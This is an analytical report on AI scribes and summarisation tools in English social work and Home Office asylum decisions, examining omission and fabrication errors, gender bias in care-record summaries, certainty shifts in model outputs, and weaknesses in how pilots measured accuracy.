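The interviews show that errors occur, but not how often, because the published accounts don't give the number of drafts that any of these examples came from. One false report of suicidal ideation in 50 drafts would be alarming, while one in 50,000 might compare well with human notes. People also retell memorable mistakes, which could make errors seem more common than they are.

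A stronger reason to think that the interviews miss errors is that no interviewee reported mistakes getting into their own records, although some had seen them in colleagues' work. Workers cannot report errors they don't notice, and omissions are harder to notice than fabrications, so fabrications could come up more often in the interviews even if omissions were more common.

### What workers gained

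Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text, from case notes to emails. Some of the Institute's interviewees said a scribe had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. One said they could see four times as many people in a month. Another had stopped working at weekends and late at night, and Bruff described people working roughly nine to five for the first time in years.

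Dumfries and Galloway first tried Magic Notes in its adult support and protection team, where Morgan said it saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council then trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use it. About 300 now do so regularly. Their enthusiasm is evidence of a benefit, but it comes from people who chose to keep using the tool, and the council has not yet repeated its pre-rollout study of working time.

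Workers also said they were more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. This could improve the record too, because a worker watching a child instead of a laptop is more likely to see a bruise, although she must still mention it aloud or add it to the draft afterwards. Some interviewees thought the scribe kept information they might have forgotten.

That last benefit matters when judging these tools, because notes written from memory late at night also have omissions, and the Climbié files show how serious they can be. A scribe that makes mistakes could still produce better records than the practice it replaces. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits, and none of the council results described below includes this comparison.

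### Two minutes or forty

Some of the workers who check drafts line by line, rather than skimming them for two minutes, told the researchers that they saved no time. This is unsurprising, because an hour's conversation at a typical 150 words a minute runs to about 9,000 words, and reading the transcript at 240 words a minute takes nearly 40 minutes. In two minutes, a reviewer can read fewer than 500 words, which is enough for a short draft but leaves no time for the transcript. She can then compare the draft only with her memory of the visit, which may be good an hour later and much worse days later.

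So quick reviewers save time partly by spending less of it looking for errors than careful reviewers do. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a passage from the Institute's report saying that some workers had seen misrepresentations that could directly lead to harm, while others were less aware of the risks. Workers who are less aware of the risks have less reason to read slowly.

Councils and suppliers both expect the social worker to correct the draft, an arrangement the industry calls a "human in the loop". Bruff found very little agreement on what this person should do, but professional rules are clear enough about the worker's responsibility. Procedures Online's *Artificial intelligence*, a guide to practice in adult social care, applies Social Work England's existing standards to AI use, including the duty to be accountable for one's practice. In Scotland, Morgan cited the professional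 code's requirement for accurate and transparent records. The Institute warned that workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes introduced by the software.

There is a good case for holding the worker responsible for the note, because she was at the visit and nobody else can correct it from memory. But she probably didn't choose the product, set her caseload or decide how long the supplier keeps the audio. Bruff asked whether some responsibility should fall on the wider system, or even on the companies that build the underlying models. Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, has since said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

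In Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note, and first-line managers then do a second check on whether the records are personal to the child and family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence", in Morgan's words. A manager can catch stock phrasing and perhaps a wrong name, but she cannot see that a note leaves out a bruise if she did not attend the visit. Removing the signs of AI drafting also conflicts with one of the Institute's aims, making AI use easier for decision-makers to identify. A judge deciding how much weight to give a sentence would want to know whether a person or a model first wrote it.

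### Why timing a pilot cannot find a missing bruise

Government and councils mostly report hours saved. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes a pilot in Swindon's adult social care that cut administrative time by 63%. The time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5. Meers and colleagues report the same 63% for Sandwell's trial of Magic Notes, and neither source explains why the figures match. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026), a trade-press article about a Microsoft product, gives that annual figure for Lancashire.

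In the invented home visit, the scribe could produce a draft that mentions the bruise or one that omits it. Both take the same time to produce, and the one without the bruise is slightly quicker to read. If the worker overlooks the omission, she makes no correction and may well rate the tool highly, so the worse draft would count as the greater success in the evaluation. Counting her edits would not help, because she does not edit errors she misses. The harm comes months later, after the pilot has ended, when a colleague relies on the note.

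In Swindon, the assessment conversation itself shrank from 90 minutes to 30. Morgan said that taking notes by hand had used up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, which would account for only 27 to 36 of the 60 minutes saved. The comparison is rough because it combines two councils and different kinds of meeting, but it raises the question of whether the shorter conversations covered the same topics. If some questions were no longer asked, an AI draft could record the conversation accurately and still lack information that those questions would have brought out.

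The emphasis on time is understandable. Managers told the Institute they were under pressure to show a return on investment, and one wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 posts the council is cutting. Morgan, by contrast, ruled out using Magic Notes to save money or raise caseloads. His position is safer for the records, because time spent on a second visit cannot be spent checking the note of the first.

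Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the Institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Bruff, however, said that some councils had run thorough evaluations and involved people with experience of care, while others wanted to do the same but lacked the staff or money.

No independent error rate for AI scribes in social work appears to have been published. Bruff said it was difficult to tell how often errors occur, and the department's account of Swindon contains no accuracy figure. Morgan, a satisfied customer, called Magic Notes accurate but offered no measurement. Beam has a commercial interest in its claims, and the one that Meers and colleagues quote is a promise to "transform social workers' productivity".

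The Institute wants central government to extend its trials of Minute, the government's own scribe, to more councils and to measure more than efficiency. It also proposes a national centre to collect evidence on AI in public services. To measure an error rate, someone would have to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and judge which differences could change a decision. This work would have to be finished before the suppliers' scheduled deletion dates.

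### Guidance, bans and deleted audio

On 20 November 2026, two government departments published national guidance for England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which covers both children's and adults' services. It is non-statutory, so it lacks the legal force of statutory guidance, which councils must normally follow. According to the accompanying announcement, it sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

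Regulators are at an earlier stage. In September the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health and care professionals, joined 10 regulators and 28 accredited registers in its *Joint Statement of Intent*. They plan to write shared principles for professionals' use of AI. The Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care, encourages AI that benefits people and makes services more effective, according to its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*. Social Work England has commissioned research on what AI means for its professional standards, presented in Research in Practice's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. Practitioners still have many doubts. Contributors to the Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report*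 (2026) saw clear opportunities in recording but consistently raised concerns about accuracy, inference and professional accountability.

Local rules conflict. Bruff found that some councils ban scribes from statutory work while others are keen to use them for it, and some police forces won't allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. He also said that health services regulate scribes as clinical devices, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, that none of the 27 scribes in use has that status. A social worker at a hospital discharge meeting could reasonably be unsure whose rules apply.

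Deleting recordings can make disputes in family courts harder to resolve. Lefley said that some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard, compared with Newcastle's limit of 120 days. She gave the example of a care case in which the council uses a parent's suicidal thoughts as part of its evidence that the legal threshold for intervention is met, and the parent replies, "I didn't say that". Without the recording, the court has the note, the parent's denial and the social worker's memory. The fabricated sentence in the Institute's study could have led to such a dispute if the worker had not checked.

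Deleting the audio also harms the other side, because a parent who did say what the record claims can blame the software, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise. Lefley pointed out that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it for criminal cases. Keeping every recording of every family creates storage and privacy problems. JUSTICE does not expect suppliers to change their products unprompted, and it wants judges, social workers and people who have been through care proceedings to help settle the standard.

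### What carers think

Meers and colleagues tested how people judge the fairness of these tools. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. Everyone read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a social worker's hour-long assessment at home. The researchers randomly assigned each carer to one of three endings, in which the social worker typed notes by hand, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used one without checking it. The carers rated the process on nine measures of fairness, five of which appear here.

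| Average rating, out of 5 | Notes by hand | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

Carers rated the unchecked summary significantly below both alternatives on eight of the nine measures. The checked summary did about as well as work done by hand on six measures (five in the paper's text, but six in its listed results). It did worse on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. The sample isn't representative of the public, though about half of these carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment.

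Participants supported AI scribes used with a more thorough review than many social workers carry out. In the scenario, Alex's social worker made sure the summary "accurately reflected what was discussed". The experiment did not test a two-minute skim, which falls somewhere between that review and no check at all. A council that cites these results as public backing for its scribe would need to show that its staff review drafts as thoroughly as Alex's social worker did.

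In written comments, a group whom Meers and colleagues call "cautious adopters" asked that the person being assessed should see the summary and be able to correct it. Few councils seem to have considered this. It would add a second reader who was in the room and could notice what the draft had left out. This suits an assessment like Alex's, where the person generally wants every need recorded. It would work less well after the invented home visit, because a mother worried about losing her son might prefer to leave the bruise out, and he is too young to object.

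## A test of softened wording in care-record summaries

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether a model summarises the same needs differently for a man and a woman, to find out whether AI wording can make people's needs sound less serious. The test concerned tools that condense notes already on file, so any softening would add to whatever those notes leave out.

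### Changing the sex and nothing else

A swap test changes one personal attribute in the source, keeps the rest the same and compares the resulting drafts. The idea comes from a definition called counterfactual fairness:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x) \quad \text{for all } y$$

Here $A$ is the person's sex, $X$ is everything else about them and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's output. The equation requires the probability of every possible output to stay the same when the sex changes from $a$ to $a'$. This works well for a single number such as an insurance premium. But two summaries of the same notes nearly always differ somewhere, so Rickman compared tone and vocabulary across many summaries instead.

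The records came from a London council and covered 3,046 older people between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used the "pen portrait" in which a social worker describes someone's needs at assessment, and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words because longer ones exceeded the memory of the computer available for confidential data. Rickman also excluded portraits that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and any that mentioned domestic violence. The method requires excluding mentions of domestic violence, but this removes some of the records in which softened wording would be most dangerous.

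Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, then copied out each portrait with the spelling corrected and wrote a second version with the sex swapped. A program checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 matched pairs, 361 of them originally about women. A minor weakness is that Llama 3 was also one of the models under test, so it summarised text it had edited.

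Four models summarised both versions of every portrait: Llama 3, Google's Gemma from the same year, and two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each used six length settings, from a maximum of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no maximum. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

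### Tone, topics and single words

Rickman measured tone with sentiment classifiers, programs that score how positive or negative a sentence is. Classifiers can themselves be biased, so Rickman first ran three of them on the matched portraits, where the scores should not depend on sex. Rickman dropped one because it scored the male and female versions differently. The other two, SiEBERT and Regard, passed. Their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, so they measure rather different things, and neither was trained on care records.

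To compare topics, Rickman listed words related to physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgment (such as "dirty" and "rude"), then counted them in the summaries. The matched portraits used these words equally often for each sex, so any difference in the summaries had to come from the summarising.

The last comparison covered every word. A regression estimated how much more often each word appeared for one sex, after allowing for the document and the length setting. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries the coefficient was 0.30, and $e^{0.30}$ is about 1.35, so the word appeared 35% more often for men. Among thousands of words, some will differ between the sexes by chance, so Rickman counted a word only if it also passed a separate test with a correction for multiple comparisons.

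| Model | SiEBERT, women minus men | Regard, women minus men | Topics that differed | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.042* | +0.0069* | Physical health, mental health and appearance, all more for men | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0055 | −0.0021 | None | 0 |
| BART | +0.0094* | −0.0036 | Subjective language, more for men | 21 |
| T5 | −0.010* | −0.0049* | None | 2 |

A plus sign means that women's summaries sounded more positive, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap. SiEBERT classed roughly four more sentences in every hundred as positive in Gemma's summaries for women than in those for men. A more positive description of care needs usually makes the needs sound smaller.

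In its summaries, Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times against 478), typically in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments. But it also used "able" more often for men (848 times against 689), so its wording was more direct about men in general, including about what they could do. Its summaries of women more often began by describing the document ("The text describes...") instead of the person.

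Such openings use up words, leaving less room for diagnoses in a summary with a tight limit. If this were the main cause, the gap should have been widest in the shortest summaries. Rickman found no sign of this in the sentiment scores, where letting the effect of sex vary with summary length did not improve the model's fit.

The two older models were less consistent. BART added a sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions" that was missing from the matching man's summary. T5's summaries of the same case description said the man was reluctant to accept cream for a rash and the woman was "verbally and physically abusive". This wording did the opposite of softening, because it made the woman sound like more of a risk to others.

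### Mr and Mrs Smith, aged 84

One pair of Gemma summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. All the example summaries in the paper use the surname Smith.

| Mr Smith | Mrs Smith | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| "complex medical history" | No medical history | Omission |
| "no care package" | Not mentioned | Omission |
| "poor mobility" | "limitations" | Softening |
| Personal care not mentioned | "independent" and able to look after herself | Omission from his summary, if the portrait says so |

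The most important omission may be that the person has no care package. An 84-year-old who lives alone, moves with difficulty and has no paid help is an obvious candidate for a prompt visit, and the second summary leaves out two of those facts.

Interpreting the last row requires the portrait, which outsiders can't see. If the portrait says that this person manages personal care, Gemma left that reassuring fact out of the man's summary; if it doesn't, Gemma fabricated the woman's independence. Comparing the two summaries can't show which is closer to the source, so Rickman separately checked for 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the portrait behind it, and found 18 cases out of about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences in diagnoses therefore came almost entirely from omission. The check did not cover words like "independent" or "complex", and Gemma could have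 added "complex" to the man's summary without support from the portrait.

Other pairs mix omission and softened wording. A man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications", which is softer and omits three diagnoses. A man's serious fall and broken bone in the neck became a woman's "current situation and her healthcare needs", which omits both the fall and the break. A man was "unable" to have chemotherapy, while for the woman it was "not recommended", which is softer and could mislead a reader about whether she had a choice.

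### From different wording to different care

Rickman's study supports the first of five premises in the argument that women would receive less care. It did not measure care decisions.

1. *The model describes a woman's needs as smaller than an identical man's.* Gemma did so on average, and repeating the test on about 400 synthetic case notes gave a similar result. The average gap was modest, at 4.5% fewer physical-health words for women. If every summary lost one such word in 22, few decisions would change. If one woman in 22 lost her whole medical history, some would.
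2. *Councils use a model that behaves like this.* According to LSE, it is unclear which models councils use. Google's response, reported in dig.watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, was that Gemma had already reached its third generation.
3. *The person deciding relies on the summary.* This is plausible, because care records can span decades and nobody has time to read all of them. An assessor who meets the woman will learn things that the summary omits, but someone deciding which cases to visit first may not meet her at all.
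4. *Milder wording leads that person to judge her needs as lower or less urgent.* *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine language models advised less intensive treatment when notes contained stigmatising language. Those were models' choices, and experiments with human readers are a separate matter.
5. *Judged need determines the care she gets.* English social care works broadly this way, although budgets and local provision also affect what people receive.

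The premise about reliance is the easiest for a council to undermine. The council could require staff to open the original assessment before they rank a case, but this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

### Newer models, and edits that change nothing

All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on current models with real care records. Rickman has released the code, so a council could run the test on its own product before launch. The swap tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover answers to medical questions or treatment recommendations, which are easier to score than summaries.

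Studies have found that a patient's sex and race still affect model outputs, by amounts that vary a good deal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on which of five commercial models was used. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports much smaller effects for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models assessed 705 dental X-rays with different labels for race or sex, and the largest shift was under 6% of one step on the rating scale. The prompt also matters. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, basic prompts produced ten significant differences between groups, while prompts that asked for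 step-by-step reasoning produced none.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added demographic labels to exam-style cases and found that 20.3% of answers changed across all the models. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of a later Gemma, changed the fewest, at 16.0%. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the model would summarise a pen portrait.

Such percentages are hard to interpret alone, because models also change their answers after edits that should make no difference. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing the sex, it changed 14.1%. They argue that a swap test needs a paraphrase baseline. When they added one to an earlier study of bias in treatment decisions, only 5 of 120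 comparisons remained significant. The same method still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Rickman's study has no such baseline. The objection is weaker there than it looks, because random sensitivity to wording should favour men in some summaries and women in others, whereas Gemma's differences ran in a consistent direction across hundreds of cases. The objection is stronger against single examples. Gemma's output varies from run to run, so two summaries of the *same* Mrs Smith might also have differed, and her pair with Mr Smith illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove it.

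*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) shows how to build a more controlled test. It changes the sex while keeping the name, then separately replaces the name with another of the same sex and race ("Keisha" becomes "Aaliyah"). The second edit should not affect the model's output, so any difference gives an idea of how much the model reacts to any new name.

### Softening that affects everyone

A swap test cannot detect a model that softens everybody's needs equally. Let $s$ be how serious the source makes a person's needs sound, and let $m$ and $w$ be how serious they sound in the man's and the woman's summaries. The man's summary loses $s - m$ and the woman's loses $s - w$. The test compares the two losses:

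$$(s - w) - (s - m) = m - w$$

The result doesn't measure how closely the summaries match the source notes. Suppose the notes rate 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. A model whose summaries rate 4 for both sexes passes the test, while one whose summaries rate 8 for men and 7 for women fails, even though its summaries are closer to the notes for both sexes.

Llama 3 showed no measured bias, but its summaries mentioned physical health less often for either sex than Gemma's did for women, the sex Gemma disadvantaged. Llama 3's summaries contained about 13,700 physical-health words for women and 13,600 for men, while Gemma's contained about 14,400 for women. This doesn't establish that Llama 3 left out more needs, because its summaries may just have been shorter and word counts don't measure coverage. But a council that compared the two models using only the swap test would not know that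 Llama 3 mentioned physical health less.

A draft summary of the invented home visit could turn the baby's bruise into "a small mark" whether the baby was a boy or a girl. Reviewers have to compare each draft with its source to find that error.

### Shifts measured against the source

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared the tone of summaries with that of their sources. They had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews, and a classifier labelled each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. Softening was more common than the reverse for every model, though only slightly for some. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined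 slanted emphasis in news summaries by 27 models and often found more of it than in summaries by people.

One remedy that Alessa and colleagues tried makes a model less likely to choose words with negative sentiment. That may be reasonable for product reviews, but in a child's file it would make the tool soften its wording by design, since "bruise", "afraid" and "hit" are all negative words.

Certainty is separate from tone, and stating a tentative finding as fact can make a person look either safer or more at risk. In Victoria Climbié's case, "possibly has scabies" became a firm diagnosis, which made her look safer. If a draft had changed "possible belt marks" to "belt marks", she would have looked more at risk.

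When recent models change how certain a finding sounds, they mostly make it sound more certain. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) labelled 9,184 findings in hospital documents by how firmly the doctor had stated each one, then asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) for handover summaries. The models left out about half the findings. Of those they kept, 38% to 42% became definite statements and about 2% became more hesitant. About a third of the labelled findings were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these are not error rates for hedged findings alone.

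With a prompt to preserve uncertainty, the share of hedged statements that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%. When asked about a single phrase, Gemini identified the right level of uncertainty 78% of the time. It apparently recognises most hedges but still drops many when it has to be brief.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording, where there is less reason to cut anything. Most of its five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it on medical text. Larger models still had the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of sentences from radiology reports, raising it in 17%. An LLM judge rated certainty, and its ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did. The human raters agreed only weakly with one another, so small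 differences between models may mean little.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly reworded its own output, it had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewording and 40% after five. A case record can be reworded repeatedly in a similar way if tools draft the note, the chronology and the assessment in turn.

For whole radiology reports, however, Belem and colleagues found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences. This is far below the rate Du and colleagues found, but the two are not directly comparable. Belem and colleagues' figure includes many sentences with no hedge to lose, and it comes from a scoring method that nobody has fully validated. Du and colleagues' rate is for marked findings in shortened text. A council could not use either figure as an estimate for its own tool.

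Home visits also differ from radiology reports because people hedge differently when they talk. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese YouTube transcripts removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges rose by a smaller amount. A mother's "I dunno, maybe the cot?" is the kind of phrase such a summary would remove. When models summarise science writing, they also drop details that limit a finding. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that the odds of containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for model summaries as for human ones. The equivalent in a case record would be turning "he hit her once, in March" into "he is violent", or "he has been calm this week" into "he is calm".

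People also change the tone of drafts. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions clinicians signed. Terms from a list of stigmatising language appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Clinicians added at least one such term to 5,453 sections and removed at least one from 3,307. The list is broad, and its most common match was "control", which is often harmless in a medical note.

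The word clinicians added most often was "states", as in "patient states that...", followed by "apparently". Both are on the list because they can suggest that the writer doubts the patient. But "states" also marks a claim as the patient's own and unconfirmed, and the same kind of marking kept "Mother reports that her partner has moved out" faithful. A tool that removed every such word to sound respectful would present unconfirmed claims as facts.

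## Home Office summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum claims often rest on one person's account of events in another country, with few documents to confirm it. A summary that drops a "maybe", or presents a claimant's statement as established fact, can therefore seriously mislead the person deciding the claim. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides these claims, and since April 2026 its caseworkers have had a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses transcripts of claimants' interviews.

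In the main asylum interview, claimants explain in detail why they fear going home. Staff usually record and transcribe it, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A caseworker called a decision-maker, who may not have conducted the interview, then grants or refuses the claim. The summarisation tool gives the decision-maker a short document to help them get to know a case or return to it after a break. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A separate tool searches country policy information and does not summarise interviews.

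*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, sets out the two stages of an asylum decision. The decision-maker first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion, a political opinion or a sexual orientation, and fears persecution because of it. They then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the claimant returns. The courts expect decision-makers to take everything material into account.

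Suppose a man tells his interviewer that police arrested him at a protest in 2021 and released him the next day. Much later in the interview he adds that they held him again "in March or April" 2022 and beat him, after finding messages from another man on his phone. A summary that leaves out the second arrest loses both the beating and a ground for the claim. A summary that turns his uncertain date into a definite one could also hurt him. If it says March 2022 and a doctor's letter puts his injuries in April, he appears to have contradicted himself, and a decision-maker may doubt the rest of his account. The lawyers cite research from 2024 in which models neglected material in the middle of long texts. This may no longer be true of the newest models, but GPT-4o dates from the same period as the research.

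### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In the first phase, from May to June 2024, 60 decision-makers used it and a comparison group of 15 worked without it. In the second phase, from September to October, 45 people used it and the comparison group again had 15. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

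Users of the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Participants logged their own times, and the Home Office does not report assigning them to groups at random, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group.

Only 26 people replied to the survey after the first phase. Of these, 20 (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 (42%) thought it gave the right amount of information, and 6 (23%) were not fully confident in it. The second survey drew six replies, which the Home Office left out.

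Technical specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them. The Home Office has not published how many of these had omissions and how many had fabrications, or whether any of the errors could have changed a decision.

Reviewers checked a small sample of decisions from each group to see whether the tool had affected them. A similar proportion was "sustained" in both groups, and no reviewer blamed the tool for a decision that was not sustained. The lawyers take this to mean that similar proportions of claims had the same outcome. But the Home Office's footnote describes Calibre, the system used, as a record of quality assessments, which suggests that a sustained decision is one that passed a quality review. On either reading, the proportion sustained does not measure how many of the important facts each summary contained.

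The sample was also too small to support much of a conclusion. The Home Office did not publish its size, but even if the review had covered all 429 logged cases and about half the decisions in each group had passed, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points either way. *A quick one from me on the stats* notes that the Home Office's own decision-quality figure for 2023/24 was 52%, so a pass rate near half is realistic. If the tool had spoiled one decision in twenty, the pilot would probably have missed it.

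### Removing faulty summaries before anyone used them

The pilot's main weakness, which a larger sample would not have fixed, was that the specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. Cases with a faulty summary went ahead in the usual way without one, so the pilot tested how people decide when someone else has already removed the bad drafts.

Let $f$ be the share of summaries that are faulty and $c$ the share of faulty ones that the specialists catch. After screening, the share of faulty summaries among those that reach decision-makers is

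$$\frac{f(1-c)}{1-fc}$$

Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries, 100 of them faulty, and specialists catch and remove 90 of the faulty ones. Decision-makers then receive 910 summaries, of which 10 (1.1%) are faulty. Without screening, they receive all 1,000, of which 100 (10%) are faulty. If half of all faulty summaries lead to a wrong decision, the screened trial would contain 5 wrong decisions in 910, too few for a small sample to detect, while live use without screening would produce 50 in 1,000. If the specialists had caught every faulty summary, the trial would have found no harm, however dangerous the errors were.

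So the pilot offers some evidence that specialist-approved summaries do no obvious harm. The Home Office could have learned more about the rejected summaries by giving them to decision-makers working on test cases, where a mistake would not have harmed a real claimant.

The 23-minute saving does not account for the time specialists spend screening summaries. To find an omission, a specialist has to read the transcript, and the comparison group spent an average of 72 minutes reviewing one. Even at twice that speed, screening would take longer than the tool saves. The department therefore seems unlikely to save any time overall if it keeps this screening, the pilot's main safeguard, in live use.

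In April 2026, shortly before the rollout, an MP asked about the tools' error rates. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, relied on the pilot in a written answer, *Asylum*.

### 45 failures in 203 summaries

The tool went live for all asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026. Between then and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an analysis built partly on freedom of information replies, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. That is a failure rate of 22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of

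$$0.222 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.222 \times 0.778}{203}} = 0.222 \pm 0.057$$

or roughly 16% to 28%. The calculation treats the 203 as a random sample. If the specialists picked difficult cases, or easy ones, the true rate could lie outside that range. Open Rights Group says the Home Office refused to explain how it tests the tools.

The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Without them, the failure rate would be 24%. If all 19 had failed, it would be 32%.

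Summaries that failed the first review or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the 56 included all 45 first-round failures and 11 summaries that had only been flagged, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of the 45 failures, or a third. Either the first reviewers were strict or the standard leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the sampled summaries were unfit for use in the first round and 15% in the second, well above the pilot's 9%. The 15% is the 30 second-round failures divided by 203, and its confidence interval runs from about 10% to 20%. The low end is close to the pilot's rate, which has its own margin of error.

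| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejecting one | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |
| Unchecked summaries | None | Available to decision-makers |

Nobody can tell from these figures whether the tool got worse, because the grounds for rejection differ too much. The pilot counted summaries with missing information as faulty, but these may pass now. A summary can now fail for being unhelpful even if it is accurate, which may not have counted as a fault in the pilot. The cases also now come from the whole country instead of two units. The model may have changed too, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the pilot began, and the first phase could have used an earlier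 model.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries written in those months. It uses an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and assumes one summary per case. The Home Office has not released the real number. A random sample of 203 is about as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the small share does not make the failure rate less reliable. But almost every summary went out without the check that every pilot summary received. If there were 70,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, about 10,000 would have failed a specialist's review.

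Decision-makers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably treats this figure as evidence of how people use the inbox more than of how good the summaries are. Decision-makers may correct for an error without reporting it, and they will not find an omission if they never open the transcript.

### How a summary can pass without the main fact

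In September 2026 the Home Office explained its marking rule in a freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or less for consistency, which measures factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, one of the form's three other criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not make a summary fail.

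Consistency is close to what the first section called precision, while relevance is closer to weighted coverage. Under the rule, a summary can therefore fail for fabrication alone but not for omission alone. For example, a summary of the invented interview could correctly describe the protest, the first arrest and the man's political views but omit the second arrest. It would deserve full marks for consistency because the transcript supports every statement. A decision-maker could also learn from it which country the man comes from and what sort of claim he is making, so a specialist could fairly call it useful for orientation. The summary would pass despite a low score for relevance.

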